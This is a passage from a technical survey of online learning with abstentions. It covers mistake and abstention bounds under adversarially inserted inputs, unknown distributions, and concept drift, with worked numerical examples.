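For k mistakes, the learner starts with a cutoff of N^(k/(k+1)). Before the first mistake, each ⊥ eliminates at least that many hypotheses, so there are at most N^(1/(k+1)) of them. The mistake leaves at most N^(k/(k+1)) hypotheses and k − 1 allowed mistakes. Repeating the argument gives the same limit for each of the k + 1 stages, so the total number of ⊥ is at most

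(k + 1) N^(1/(k+1)).

### Fewer abstentions without fewer labels

These savings require the learner to see the true labels of the examples it predicts. Balsubramani notes that seeing these labels makes no difference in KWIK, because a learner that is never wrong learns nothing new from them. But when mistakes are possible, the learner needs the label to find out that it has made one.

Suppose the learner sees a label only when it outputs ⊥. The adversary can then present each of the 1,023 inputs between neighbouring thresholds repeatedly until the learner outputs ⊥. A deterministic learner that guarantees at most k mistakes can't predict more than 2k times on the same disputed input, because one of the two possible labels would make more than k of those predictions wrong. It must then output ⊥, and the label 0 again eliminates only one threshold. The learner therefore still needs 1,023 labels,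 and for k = 10 the adversary can force them within 21,483 rounds.

The trade-off therefore applies to a learner that passes difficult inputs to someone else but later finds out all the correct answers. If labels cost money, allowing some mistakes doesn't reduce the worst-case number of labels needed to learn thresholds. Helmbold and Panizza's algorithm can use fewer labels because it requests them at random and limits only the expected number of mistakes.

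### The extended Littlestone dimension

Sayedi and colleagues' formula depends only on the number of hypotheses, not on how they are related. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the exact worst case for each class. The learner sees every label in their model too.

The extended Littlestone dimension builds on the trees that define the Littlestone dimension, in which each node holds an input and has one branch for each label. In the extended trees, each node also specifies which label the adversary reveals if the learner outputs ⊥. If the learner predicts a label, the adversary reveals the opposite one. For k allowed mistakes, the dimension is the largest number m such that, on some extended tree, every path with at most k mistakes has at least m rounds, each of which is either a mistake or a ⊥.

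The best deterministic learner follows from this definition. It keeps the version space and chooses its output as follows.

1. If all the hypotheses agree on x, it predicts their label.
2. If they disagree and it has no mistakes left, it outputs ⊥.
3. Otherwise it compares three values. For each possible prediction, it computes the extended dimension of the hypotheses that would remain if the prediction were wrong, with one fewer mistake allowed. For ⊥, it takes the larger of the dimensions that the two possible labels would leave, with the same number of mistakes allowed.
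4. It chooses the output with the smallest value.

Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer costly rounds with the same number of allowed mistakes. For N thresholds, the dimension is the largest t for which

C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ N,

where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from t. The table applies this formula to 1,024 thresholds and compares it with the general bound.

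| Mistakes allowed | General bound on ⊥ | Exact worst case, mistakes and ⊥ together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 64 | 44 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 22 | 12 |
| 4 | 20 | 11 |
| 5 | 19 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 |

Allowing the first two mistakes accounts for most of the reduction in the total. A learner allowed five mistakes has as low a total as one that never outputs ⊥ and may make ten. If a ⊥ is less harmful than a mistake, the learner allowed five mistakes does better in the worst case.

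The dimension can also be infinite. For thresholds anywhere on [0,1], it is infinite for every k because the Littlestone dimension is infinite. Another example is the class of rules that give the same label to all but at most l inputs from an infinite set. A learner allowed l mistakes never has to output ⊥, since it can predict the usual label and err only on the exceptions, but a learner allowed fewer mistakes may have to output ⊥ forever.

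### Faster algorithms for two classes

Enumeration and similar algorithms check the hypotheses one by one, which can take exponential time. Sayedi and colleagues give faster algorithms for two classes. In the first, each input has some of n features, and its label is 1 if at least one of those features is in an unknown relevant set. An ordinary online learner may make n mistakes on this class.

The learner sorts the features into relevant, irrelevant and undecided. If an input has a relevant feature, the label must be 1, and if all its features are irrelevant, it must be 0. Otherwise, the learner outputs ⊥ if exactly one of the input's features is undecided, and predicts 1 if more are. Each ⊥ settles one feature, and each wrong prediction shows that at least two undecided features are irrelevant. So with n features and M mistakes, the learner outputs ⊥ at most n − 2M times. With 100 features,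 it may make 50 mistakes and never output ⊥, or output ⊥ 100 times and make no mistakes. A refined version makes at most n/3 mistakes but may output ⊥ up to 3n/2 − 3M times.

The second class consists of linear classifiers that separate the data with a margin γ, measured with the weight vector and all inputs scaled to length 1. The learner can't count these classifiers, so it measures the volume of the weight vectors that are still possible. To estimate how this volume splits between the two labels, it draws random vectors from it. If one label has only a small share, the learner predicts the other, and otherwise it outputs ⊥. With k allowed mistakes, the number of ⊥ is of order

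R^(1/k) ln R, where R = (1 + √d/γ)ᵈ.

Ignoring constants, the bound for d = 2 and γ = 0.1 is about 1,250 if one mistake is allowed and 16 if five are. In ten dimensions, the bound is still about 37,000 with five allowed mistakes, so the number of allowed mistakes has to grow with the dimension for the bound to stay useful.

### When no hypothesis is right

The enumeration algorithm depends completely on h* being in the class. Suppose the true threshold is 0.7, but the first input, 0.3, is an exception labeled 1. The learner then discards every threshold above 0.3, including the right one. All the remaining hypotheses assign 1 to inputs between 0.3 and 0.7, so the learner predicts 1 for those inputs and never requests their labels. If the inputs are uniform on [0,1], it is wrong about 40% of the time for the rest of the stream.

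With two possible labels, the learner also cannot detect the problem. It requests a label only if some remaining hypotheses predict 0 and others predict 1, so at least one hypothesis survives either answer and the version space never becomes empty. With real-valued labels, the learner may detect the problem, but only if it happens to request a label that no remaining hypothesis predicted.

The KWIK definition also doesn't require accurate predictions when h* is outside the class, but it still limits how many times the learner can output ⊥. A learner that has reached this limit must therefore predict even if no hypothesis in its class fits. Li and colleagues left adapting KWIK to this case as an open problem.

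Zhang and Chaudhuri study the case where the labels follow some hypothesis in the class except on at most l inputs. Even with one exception and a single hypothesis in the class, a learner that may never be wrong can be forced to output ⊥ forever, because any new input might be the exception. For some finite classes, no learner allowed fewer than l mistakes can limit how often it outputs ⊥. For some infinite classes with Littlestone dimension d, a learner must be allowed at least l + d mistakes to do so. These limits also hold for learners that randomize their predictions.

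If k is at least l, a finite class of N hypotheses again has a finite bound. The number of mistakes and ⊥ together is at most

e(k + 1) N^(1/(k + 1 − l)).

For 1,024 hypotheses and one exception, this is about 5,570 if the learner is allowed one mistake, 261 if it is allowed two, and 65 if it is allowed five. The learner still has to see every label and know an upper bound on the number of exceptions.

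In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) extend KWIK to cases where even the best hypothesis in the class may have some approximation error. They show that an efficient agnostic KWIK learner still leads to an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but that learning can be substantially slower than in standard KWIK, even for simple problems.

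When the learner is fitting a line through the origin, a small error in the labels can increase the number it has to request. If the labels are exactly wx, one label at any nonzero x determines w. Suppose instead that the labels may differ from wx by up to 0.001 and that the learner has to predict them to within 0.002. A label of 0 at x = 1/1,024 leaves every slope between −1.024 and 1.024 possible. The label at x = 1/512 could then be anywhere between −0.003 and 0.003, so the learner has to output ⊥. If every label is 0, the same happens each time x doubles, and the learner has requested 11 labels instead of one by the time x reaches 1.

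### Later variants

In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison use a framework that combines KWIK with ordinary mistake-bound learning. Their agent learns from a teacher's demonstrations but can also explore on its own.

*Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) reverses the feedback, so the learner sees the label only when it predicts. Each abstention incurs a fixed loss c between 0 and 1. This fits a voice assistant that asks a user to rephrase a question instead of answering it, and so gets no feedback on whether its first answer would have been right.

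The learner follows a set of K experts, each of which has both a classifier and a rule for when to abstain. When the learner predicts, it can work out the loss of every expert. When it abstains, it knows only the losses of the experts that also abstain, which are all c. Cortes and colleagues adapt exponential weights to this feedback and show that, with no assumptions about the inputs or labels,

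expected regret ≤ √(2(c² + 1) T ln K).

For T = 100,000, K = 100 and c = 0.2, the bound is about 979, close to the 960 for a learner that sees every label. The bound compares the learner with the best expert's total loss from mistakes and abstentions, so unlike in KWIK, the learner may be wrong often if every expert is. Abstaining also no longer provides information about a difficult input. Blanchard and colleagues instead change the loss so that the learner can abstain without penalty on inputs that an adversary has inserted.

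## Abstention when an adversary inserts inputs into an i.i.d. stream

A KWIK learner may have to abstain often because an adversary can choose every input. If some inputs are drawn from one distribution, a learner can aim to answer most of those and abstain mainly on the rest. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) introduced a model for this situation in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. Their motivating examples are a doctor who declines to diagnose unusual symptoms and a self-driving car that hands control to the driver in unfamiliar weather.

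### The injection model

Before the stream begins, the adversary picks a clean distribution μ and a true hypothesis h* from the learner's class. Round t runs as follows.

1. The adversary decides whether to insert an input.
2. If it does, it can choose any input. Otherwise the input is a fresh draw from μ.
3. The learner sees the input, but not where it came from, and outputs 0, 1 or ⊥.
4. The correct label is h*(x), even if the adversary inserted x.

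A wrong prediction counts as a mistake whether the input is clean or inserted. An abstention counts against the learner only if the input is clean, so the learner can abstain on any number of inserted inputs without penalty.

With full feedback, the learner sees the label after every round, including those where it abstains. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that predicts which way a program will branch so that it can start work early. If it waits instead, it still observes which branch the program takes. With censored feedback, the learner doesn't see the label when it abstains.

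The learner incurs no penalty for labels in either case. The theorems for this model bound mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs, not the number of label requests. If every ⊥ were a label request, the total would also include requests on inserted inputs, and the theorems don't limit how often the learner abstains on those.

For thresholds, the difference can be large. Suppose the learner follows CAL but abstains where CAL would request a label, so it never makes a mistake. As in an i.i.d. stream, the n-th clean input falls in the gap around θ with probability at most 2/n, because at most two of the first n clean inputs would fall in the gap left by the others, and each is equally likely to come last. Inserted inputs can only shrink the gap, so the expected number of clean abstentions over 100,000 rounds is at most about 24. But if the adversary uses 99,000 of those rounds for a binary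 search, the learner may also abstain on all the inserted inputs.

### From disagreement to shattering probability

For many other classes, abstaining on every disputed input is too cautious. Suppose the inputs are numbers and the label is 1 inside a single unknown interval and 0 outside it. However many 0s the learner has seen, a new input could still lie in a tiny interval that contains none of the earlier inputs, so a learner that must never be wrong would abstain on every new input until it saw a 1.

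Goel and colleagues suggest a simple alternative for labels that are 1 on up to d intervals. The learner predicts a label if the nearest labelled inputs on both sides of the new input share it, and otherwise abstains. Each mistake reveals a new interval or a new gap between intervals, so there are at most d mistakes. The number of clean abstentions is of order d log T. This learner sometimes predicts when the past data don't determine the label, at the risk of a few mistakes.

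Goel and colleagues extend this idea to other classes with the shattering probability. For a set V of remaining hypotheses, ρₖ(V) is the probability that V shatters k independent draws from μ, meaning that V allows every labelling of them. When k = 1, this is the probability that a clean input falls in the disagreement region.

In the single-interval example, suppose 998 uniform inputs on [0,1] have all had the label 0. Then ρ₁ is still 1, because the interval could contain any single new input, so the hypotheses in V disagree about almost every input. But V shatters two new inputs, allowing all four labelings, only if one interval can contain both without containing an earlier input. This requires that no earlier input lies between them, so ρ₂ averages only 0.2%.

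The algorithm of Goel and colleagues starts with k equal to the VC dimension d. For each new input, it computes the value ρₖ would take under each of the two possible labels. If both values are at least 60% of the current one, the learner abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that gives the larger value. Once ρₖ falls to T⁻ᵏ, the learner reduces k by 1. Against any adversary, the expected number of mistakes is of order d² log T, and the expected number of clean abstentions is at most 6d. Goel and colleagues conjectured that the mistake bound should be linear in d rather than quadratic.

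### The weighted potential

Blanchard and colleagues proved this conjecture by combining all the shattering probabilities into one quantity, the weighted potential:

Θ(V) = 1 + βρ₁(V) + β²ρ₂(V) + … + βᵈρ_d(V).

The parameter β is positive, and a larger value means more mistakes but fewer clean abstentions. The learner must know μ to calculate Θ. For each input x, it proceeds as follows.

1. It calculates Θ for the hypotheses in V that label x with 0, and again for those that label it with 1.
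2. If both values are greater than ¾Θ(V), it abstains.
3. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value.
4. If the prediction is wrong, it removes the hypotheses that made the same error. In all other cases it leaves V unchanged.

After a mistake, the hypotheses with the smaller value remain, so Θ falls to at most three quarters of what it was. It starts no higher than (1 + β)ᵈ and can't fall below 1, because h* always remains in V. Therefore

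mistakes ≤ d ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3).

The bound on clean abstentions uses a fact about shattering. If the hypotheses that label x with 0 shatter a set of draws, and those that label it with 1 also shatter the set, then V shatters the set together with x. Let E(x) be the sum of βᵏ times the probability that V shatters x together with k clean draws, for k from 0 to d − 1. Then

Θ(V with x labelled 0) + Θ(V with x labelled 1) ≤ Θ(V) + E(x).

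When the learner abstains, the left side is more than 1½ times Θ(V), so E(x) is greater than ½Θ(V). But if x is clean, it is just one more draw from μ. The average of E(x) is then ρ₁ + βρ₂ + … + βᵈ⁻¹ρ_d, which is at most Θ(V)/β. By Markov's inequality, the learner abstains on a clean input with probability at most 2/β, so

expected clean abstentions ≤ 2T/β.

For d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, setting β = T gives at most about 480 mistakes and two expected clean abstentions, however many inputs the adversary inserts. The earlier bounds are roughly 1,400 mistakes and 60 clean abstentions. With β = 100T, the new bounds are about 640 mistakes and 0.02 clean abstentions.

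For example, with thresholds and uniform clean inputs, a gap of length g gives Θ = 1 + βg, because no two inputs can be shattered. An input in the gap splits it in two, and the shorter part is at most g/2. With β = 1,000,000, the learner therefore always predicts while the gap is longer than one millionth, even though the data don't determine the label. Each mistake at least halves the gap. Once the gap is shorter than a third of a millionth, the learner abstains on every input inside it, but few clean inputs land there. An adversary can cause at most 22 mistakes, whereas the binary search in the first section forces about half a million on a learner that always predicts.

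The learner has to know μ very accurately, because it relies on probabilities as small as T⁻ᵈ. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, point out that directly estimating the probabilities in the original algorithm would take a number of samples that grows as T raised to a multiple of d. Computing the potential also typically takes time exponential in d.

### When the clean distribution is unknown

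A learner that doesn't know μ might try to estimate shattering probabilities from past inputs. To estimate ρ₁, for example, it could remove each past example in turn and check whether the others determine its label. This works well when all the inputs are clean. If 100 distinct inputs fall on both sides of a threshold, only the nearest input on each side has a label that the others don't determine, so the estimate is 2%. But if the adversary inserts 900 copies of an input far from the threshold, the estimate falls to 0.2%, although the gap between the two nearest inputs hasn't changed.

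Goel and colleagues avoided this problem for two kinds of class. One consists of axis-aligned boxes in p dimensions, where the label is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. The learner tracks the smallest box that contains all the inputs labelled 1 so far. When the label of a new input outside this box is in doubt, the learner predicts 0 if at least α earlier inputs lie between the box and the new input in some coordinate. Otherwise it abstains.

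If the prediction is wrong, the box expands past those α inputs. The box can pass each input at most once per coordinate, so the learner makes at most pT/α mistakes. Whatever the adversary inserts, among any n clean inputs there are at most 2(α + p) on which the learner could abstain if that input came last. The probability of abstaining on the n-th clean input is therefore at most 2(α + p)/n.

With the best α, the bounds on both errors are of order √(pT log T). For p = 2 and a million rounds, they are about 5,300 mistakes and 10,600 clean abstentions. If the learner knew μ, the weighted potential would give 192 mistakes and two clean abstentions. For classes of VC dimension 1, Goel and colleagues also proved bounds of order √(T log T). They left open whether any learner could succeed on all classes of finite VC dimension, and whether errors of order √T were necessary.

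### Why not knowing the distribution is costly

In February 2026, Edelman and Goel proved that errors of order √T are unavoidable, even for some classes of VC dimension 1. In their example, the inputs are the nodes of a tree. Each hypothesis assigns 1 to the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf and 0 to all others.

Suppose the stream has a million rounds, divided into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. In the first block, each input is one of the root's 1,000 children, chosen at random, and only the child on the true path has the label 1. In each later block, the inputs are children of the next node on the path. The adversary picks one block at random to be clean and inserts the inputs in all the others. The blocks look alike, so the learner can't tell which one is clean.

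Until the child with label 1 appears in a block, the learner can't be sure of the label of any child it hasn't seen before. If it predicts, it is wrong with probability at least 1/1,000, and if it abstains, the input is clean with probability 1/1,000. On average, about 430 such inputs appear in each block, or 430,000 in the whole stream, so the expected total of mistakes and clean abstentions is at least about 430. A learner that knew μ would recognize the clean block, so it could abstain on all new children in the other blocks and predict 0 for those in the clean block, making at most one mistake.

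The older PQ learning model, by Goldwasser and colleagues, gives the learner more information than the injection model does. The learner receives labelled training data from a distribution P and the complete set of unlabelled test inputs, some of which may come from an adversary. It must make few errors on the test inputs it answers and rarely abstain on inputs from P. As Edelman and Goel note, an online learner in the injection model has no clean training set and must decide whether to answer each input as it arrives.

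### From two-dimensional classifiers to all VC classes

Edelman and Goel use robust witnesses to obtain upper bounds. A robust witness for an input is a small set of past examples that provides evidence for the input's label and that no further correctly labelled examples can invalidate. The learner scores every set of k past examples by how much uncertainty about the set remains, and adds up the scores. If one possible label for the new input would reduce the total by at least a given amount, the learner predicts the other label, so every mistake reduces the total by at least that amount. If neither label would reduce the total enough, the learner abstains.

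They applied this method to straight lines that divide the plane into two classes. The score for a pair of past examples is the number of answers still possible when asking which one lies farther towards the positive side. Any large enough set of labelled points contains one whose label follows from the other labels and one such comparison. The total error over T rounds is then of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000. The method gave no bound for linear classifiers in three or more dimensions.

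Also in February 2026, Yu and Blanchard's *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension. Their algorithm, AbstainBoost, combines many weak learners. Each one treats a particular small set of rounds as clean and estimates shattering probabilities from the inputs in those rounds. One of these sets is clean, but the algorithm has no way to identify it, so it runs a weak learner for every possible set and every labelling of it.

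AbstainBoost drops weak learners that have made too many mistakes and takes majority votes among the rest. It also ignores a certain number of early predictions from each weak learner. Each learner that votes has therefore made many predictions with few mistakes, so most of its predictions are right.

Against an oblivious adversary, for any α between 0 and 1/3, AbstainBoost makes on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and d²T^(1−α)(log T)^(5/3) clean abstentions. With α = 1/4, both grow as T^(3/4), apart from the factors of d and log T. Over a million rounds, however, the logarithmic factor is about 80, so even with d = 1 and without constants, this bound on clean abstentions exceeds the length of the stream. The algorithm also uses too many weak learners to be practical. Yu and Blanchard proved that, for some class of VC dimension 1, every learner has at least T^α/32 expected mistakes or at least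 T^(1−α)/2 expected clean abstentions against some oblivious adversary. This left a gap between the upper bound of order T^(3α) on mistakes and the lower bound of order T^α.

### The matching trade-off

Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap later in 2026 with a version of the weighted potential that doesn't require μ. A set of past inputs is free if every labelling of the set is consistent with the labels of all other past inputs. Each free set of k inputs adds βᵏ to the potential, so the empty set adds 1. Because the learner doesn't divide by the number of past inputs, an adversary can't dilute the potential by inserting copies. The learner again abstains if both labels would leave more than three quarters of the current potential, and otherwise predicts the label that would leave more.

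Unlike the earlier potential, this one can grow by a factor of up to 1 + β with each new input, while a mistake reduces it by at least a quarter. The number of mistakes is therefore at most about 3.5βT when β is small. In any history, at most about 2d/β examples would make the learner abstain if they came last. Clean inputs arrive in random order, so the learner abstains on the n-th with probability at most about 2d/(βn). Summing over the stream bounds the expected number of abstentions on clean inputs by order (d/β) log T. A refined version gives older inputs more weight and removes the logarithm.

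With β proportional to T^(α−1), for any fixed α from 0 up to but not including 1, the refined learner makes

O(T^α) mistakes and O(dT^(1−α)) expected clean abstentions.

Blanchard and colleagues show that this trade-off is the best possible by combining d independent copies of the tree example. On the resulting class, every learner must have, in expectation, mistakes of order T^α or clean abstentions of order dT^(1−α). Easier classes allow much better results. For thresholds with distinct inputs, only the two inputs next to the gap are free, so for small β the learner abstains throughout the gap and never makes a mistake.

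For d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, setting β = √(d/T) gives bounds of about 10,900 mistakes and 38,700 clean abstentions for the unrefined version. With known μ, the bounds are 480 mistakes and two clean abstentions.

The table leaves out constants and, where μ is unknown, logarithmic factors.

| Result | Clean distribution | Class | Adversary | Mistakes | Clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
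| Goel and colleagues | Known | VC dimension d | Adaptive | d² log T | d |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Known | VC dimension d | Adaptive | d log T | 1 |
| Goel and colleagues | Unknown | VC dimension 1 | Adaptive | √T | √T |
| Edelman and Goel | Unknown | Lines in the plane | Adaptive | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Yu and Blanchard | Unknown | VC dimension d | Oblivious | T^(3α) | d²T^(1−α) |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Unknown | VC dimension d | Oblivious | T^α | dT^(1−α) |

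### When abstaining hides the label

Censored feedback doesn't affect the weighted potential with known μ, because the learner uses a label only after a wrong prediction. With unknown μ, the learner can't simply keep the examples whose labels it has seen. Its own decisions determine which examples these are, so the clean ones among them no longer arrive in random order.

Blanchard and colleagues solve this by storing every input without its label. The learner still uses labels to remove hypotheses after mistakes, but it periodically restores the whole class, which limits how many sets of hypotheses the proof has to consider. With d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and β = √(d/T), the learner restores the class about every 43,700 rounds. Against an oblivious adversary, the trade-off stays the same up to constant factors, apart from an extra term of order d log³ T in the number of clean abstentions.

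Apple tasting is an older problem with a similar restriction on feedback. The learner accepts or rejects each apple and finds out whether it was good only if it accepts. Rejecting is much like abstaining under censored feedback, except that rejecting a good apple always counts as a mistake, while abstaining on an inserted input carries no penalty in the injection model.

### Adaptive adversaries

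If μ is known, the weighted potential also works against an adaptive adversary, because the probability of abstaining on the next clean input is at most 2/β whatever has happened before.

When μ is unknown, the proof for general classes compares different orders of the clean inputs while keeping the inserted ones fixed. This comparison fails if the adversary is adaptive. Such an adversary might insert inputs close to the clean ones it has just seen, so it would have inserted different inputs if the clean ones had come in a different order. The proofs for boxes and classes of VC dimension 1 avoid this problem because they bound how many clean inputs any insertions could affect.

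Yu and Blanchard obtained results for more classes by adding a second condition, a finite reduction dimension. It limits how many different sets of labellings of n inputs can remain after the learner has used a given number of labelled examples to eliminate hypotheses. Linear classifiers satisfy this condition in any finite number of dimensions. For these classes, Blanchard and colleagues recover the trade-off between T^α and T^(1−α), even with censored feedback, but with additional factors. For linear classifiers in p dimensions, the bounds are of order

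T^α + p⁵ log⁵ T mistakes and p⁵T^(1−α) log⁵ T clean abstentions.

Even for p = 2 and a million rounds, p⁵ log⁵ T is about 16 million, so the guarantee is useful only for much longer streams.

No one yet knows whether a learner can keep both errors well below T for every class of finite VC dimension when μ is unknown and the adversary is adaptive. The lower bound for oblivious adversaries also applies to adaptive ones, but no one has shown that adaptive ones can force a worse trade-off. Blanchard and colleagues also leave open whether any efficient algorithm can achieve guarantees like theirs. All these results require correct labels, even for inserted inputs.

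## Guarantees when the distribution or the labelling rule drifts

The injection model keeps one clean distribution and one labelling rule for the whole stream, but both can change. A spam filter may start to receive messages on new topics, which is input drift. Its old labels stay correct but may not determine the labels of the new inputs. The filter's users may also start to welcome newsletters they used to reject, which is concept drift. Old labels can then become wrong, and a learner that has stopped requesting labels can't detect this.

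### Input drift within a limited family

Suppose the inputs are still independent, but each round has its own distribution. One way to limit the drift is to require consecutive distributions to be close in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs. Yang points out that this limit is too weak, because the distributions can keep shifting probability into regions where the learner is uncertain.

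For example, each distribution might put 99% of its probability on an input whose label the learner knows and 1% on the next midpoint in a binary search for a threshold. Consecutive distributions differ by only 1%, but the label of each new midpoint is a coin flip. A learner that predicts before it sees the label makes about 500 mistakes in 100,000 rounds, even if it requests every label, and its mistakes grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

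Yang therefore restricts the family of distributions that can occur. For every ε, some finite set of distributions must approximate every member of the family to within ε. To get explicit rates, she assumes that the size of this set is at most of order ε^(−m) for some constant m. Densities on [0,1] with a bounded slope satisfy this with m = 1, and similar densities in n dimensions satisfy it with m = n. The sorted stream from the first section doesn't fit this model well. Each round has its own single-point distribution, and any two of these are at distance 1, so the approximating set would have to be as large as the stream.

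The learner in this analysis follows CAL, except that it always predicts before it decides whether to request the label. The proof assigns each round to the nearest distribution in the approximating set. Rounds with the same assignment behave almost like an i.i.d. stream, and each such stream adds at most order d log² T mistakes, where d is the VC dimension. The approximation adds order εT. With the best ε, the bounds are

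mistakes = O(d^(1/(m+1)) T^(m/(m+1)) log² T),

labels = O(θ d^(1/(m+1)) T^(m/(m+1)) log² T).

Here θ is a version of the disagreement coefficient from the i.i.d. result for SAGE. For thresholds it is again at most 2.

For T = 100,000 and d = 1, the power of T in the mistake bound is 316 if m = 1, 2,154 if m = 2 and about 35,000 if m = 10. The bound also has a factor of log² T, which is about 133, so even for m = 1 it is about 42,000 before constants. The theorem mainly shows that the error rate goes to zero and how fast.

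The power of T is the best possible for linear classifiers and most other geometric classes. For example, with the same midpoints and m = 1, a family can contain 316 distributions that each put a probability of 1/316 on a different midpoint. If each distribution lasts 316 rounds, its midpoint appears at least once with probability 63%, and the learner gets its first appearance wrong half the time. The learner therefore makes about 100 mistakes, whichever labels it requests. Yang also proves that a learner with the optimal order of mistakes must request labels at the same rate.

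If the learner can request a label before it predicts, CAL again makes no mistakes, so input drift affects only the number of labels.

With noisy labels, Yang uses a version of CAL that tolerates some errors and discards its data at rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on. She assumes, as in the i.i.d. result for Selective Sampler, that the probability of a small margin is bounded by a power α of the margin. For m = 1 and α = 1, ignoring θ and logarithmic factors, the excess mistakes grow as T^(2/3) and the labels as T^(5/6). The lower bounds are of order T^(1/2) and T^(3/4). For T = 100,000, the upper bounds correspond to about 2,150 mistakes and 14,700 labels, and the lower bounds to about 316 and 5,600.

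### Hidden domains

These bounds depend on the size of the family, even when the stream is easy. In *Active Online Learning with Hidden Shifting Domains*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2020) proved a bound that depends on the stream itself. They divide the stream into domains, such as the topics in a feed of tweets, and the domains can alternate in any order. Domain u lasts for T_u rounds in total, and its inputs span d_u dimensions. The learner doesn't know which domain an input belongs to or how many domains there are.

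The task is regression. Each label is f*(x) plus noise, where f* is a single linear function that must be correct in every domain. Regret is the sum of (ŷ − f*(x))² over the stream, where ŷ is the prediction. An oblivious adversary chooses the inputs.

Their algorithm, QuFUR, is a randomized variant of BBQ. Like BBQ, it uses the statistic r to measure how unfamiliar an input is, but it leaves the current input out of A. It then requests the label with probability min(1, ar), for a parameter a. (The full version caps r at 1 and multiplies it by a factor for the noise.)

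Suppose a = 4 and the learner has 399 labels in one direction. Then r is 1/400 for inputs in that direction, and the learner requests 1% of their labels. When an input arrives in a completely new direction, r is 1 and the learner always requests the label. In an experiment with rotated images of digits, the request probability rose abruptly when the domain changed.

The same formula determines the total number of labels. In a one-dimensional domain, r is 1/(n + 1) after n labels, so the next request takes about (n + 1)/a rounds. After T_u rounds, the learner has requested about √(2aT_u) labels, or √(2ad_uT_u) if the domain has d_u dimensions. The regret in each round is at most of order r, which adds up to about the number of labels divided by a. Setting a to use a budget of B labels gives

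regret = O((Σ √(d_uT_u))² / B),

up to logarithmic factors and for budgets that are not too large. The sum runs over all domains. Chen and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, again up to logarithms, for a wide range of domain sizes and budgets.

For example, suppose a difficult domain has 50 dimensions and lasts 5,000 rounds, while an easy one has one dimension and lasts 95,000. Ignoring constants, the bound with 2,000 labels is 327 if they are divided in the best way, with about 1,240 for the difficult domain and 760 for the easy one. A learner that requests 2% of labels at random has a bound of 2,550, because only about 100 of its labels come from the difficult domain. QuFUR achieves the bound corresponding to the best division without being told which rounds belong to each domain.

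However, the right value of a depends on the domains. When the learner knows only its budget, it runs about 3 log₂ T copies of the request rule with different values of a and requests a label whenever any copy would. For T = 100,000, each of the roughly 50 copies can use only 40 of the 2,000 labels. This loss is hidden in the logarithmic factors and could cancel the advantage over random requests in the example.

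Chen and colleagues also extend the method to nonlinear models and adaptive adversaries, replacing d_u with the eluder dimension. For linear models, this bound is larger by a factor of the full dimension d.

All these guarantees assume that old labels remain correct. If f* changed in a direction that already had 399 labels, QuFUR would still request about 1% of the labels there, but each new label would be averaged with hundreds of outdated ones.

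### Choosing how much history to keep

CAL can fail to recover from concept drift. Suppose the inputs are uniform on [0,1] and the true threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.6 after 10,000 rounds. By then the disagreement region has an expected length of about 0.0002. CAL requests labels only inside this region, and those labels are all consistent with a threshold near 0.5. It therefore mislabels about 10% of the next 90,000 inputs, or about 9,000.

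When the labelling rule drifts, the learner has to discard old labels. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) studies how many it should keep. In the paper's model, the inputs are i.i.d., but the labelling rule can change in every round. The drift rate Δ is the largest probability that a random input's label changes from one round to the next. The rule always belongs to a class of VC dimension d, and its changes don't depend on the inputs.

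If the learner fits a hypothesis to the n most recent labels, its probability of error is at most of order

Δn/2 + (d/n) log(n/d).

The first term is the error from out-of-date labels, and the second is the error from having too few labels. Ignoring the logarithm, the best n is √(2d/Δ), and the error is √(2dΔ). For d = 2 and Δ = 1/10,000, the learner should keep 200 labels, which makes each term 1%. Keeping 20 or 2,000 labels instead raises the total from 2% to about 10%.

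An older method by Helmbold and Long needs to know the drift rates to choose n, the number of recent rounds to learn from. Hanneke and colleagues choose n from the data. Their learner looks for the longest recent history on which some hypothesis makes only about d log n mistakes, and checks that the same hypothesis also fits every shorter recent history. When the rule changes quickly, no hypothesis fits a long history, so the learner uses a shorter one. The error bound keeps the same form even if the drift rate varies over time. But this test uses the label of every round, so it doesn't help a learner that tries to request few labels.

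With a constant drift rate, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to T. The learner can make it grow more slowly than T if the sum of the drift rates over the stream does too. For lines through the origin that classify points on a circle, Hanneke and colleagues prove that this condition is also necessary. An adversary can flip a coin in each round to decide how the line turns, and past labels can't reveal the result.

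### Requesting fewer labels under concept drift

The active version of the method divides the stream into batches of about √(d/Δ) rounds and starts again in each one.

1. The learner starts with the whole hypothesis class.
2. It predicts with one of the remaining hypotheses and then requests the label if any of them disagree about the input.
3. After 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds, it removes hypotheses that made many more mistakes than the best one. It tolerates a few extra mistakes, because drift within the batch may have changed some labels.
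4. At the end of the batch, it discards everything and returns to step 1.

The learner has to know Δ to choose the length of the batches. Up to logarithmic factors, Hanneke and colleagues prove that

expected mistakes = O(√(dΔ) T),

expected labels = O(θ√(dΔ) T).

Suppose CAL is learning a threshold with Δ = 1/10,000 and restarts every 100 rounds. If drift within each batch didn't change any of the labels, CAL would request about nine labels per batch, or about 9,000 over 100,000 rounds, compared with 23 if the threshold never moved and no restarts were needed. It would still skip about 91% of the labels, but the number it requests would grow in proportion to the length of the stream.

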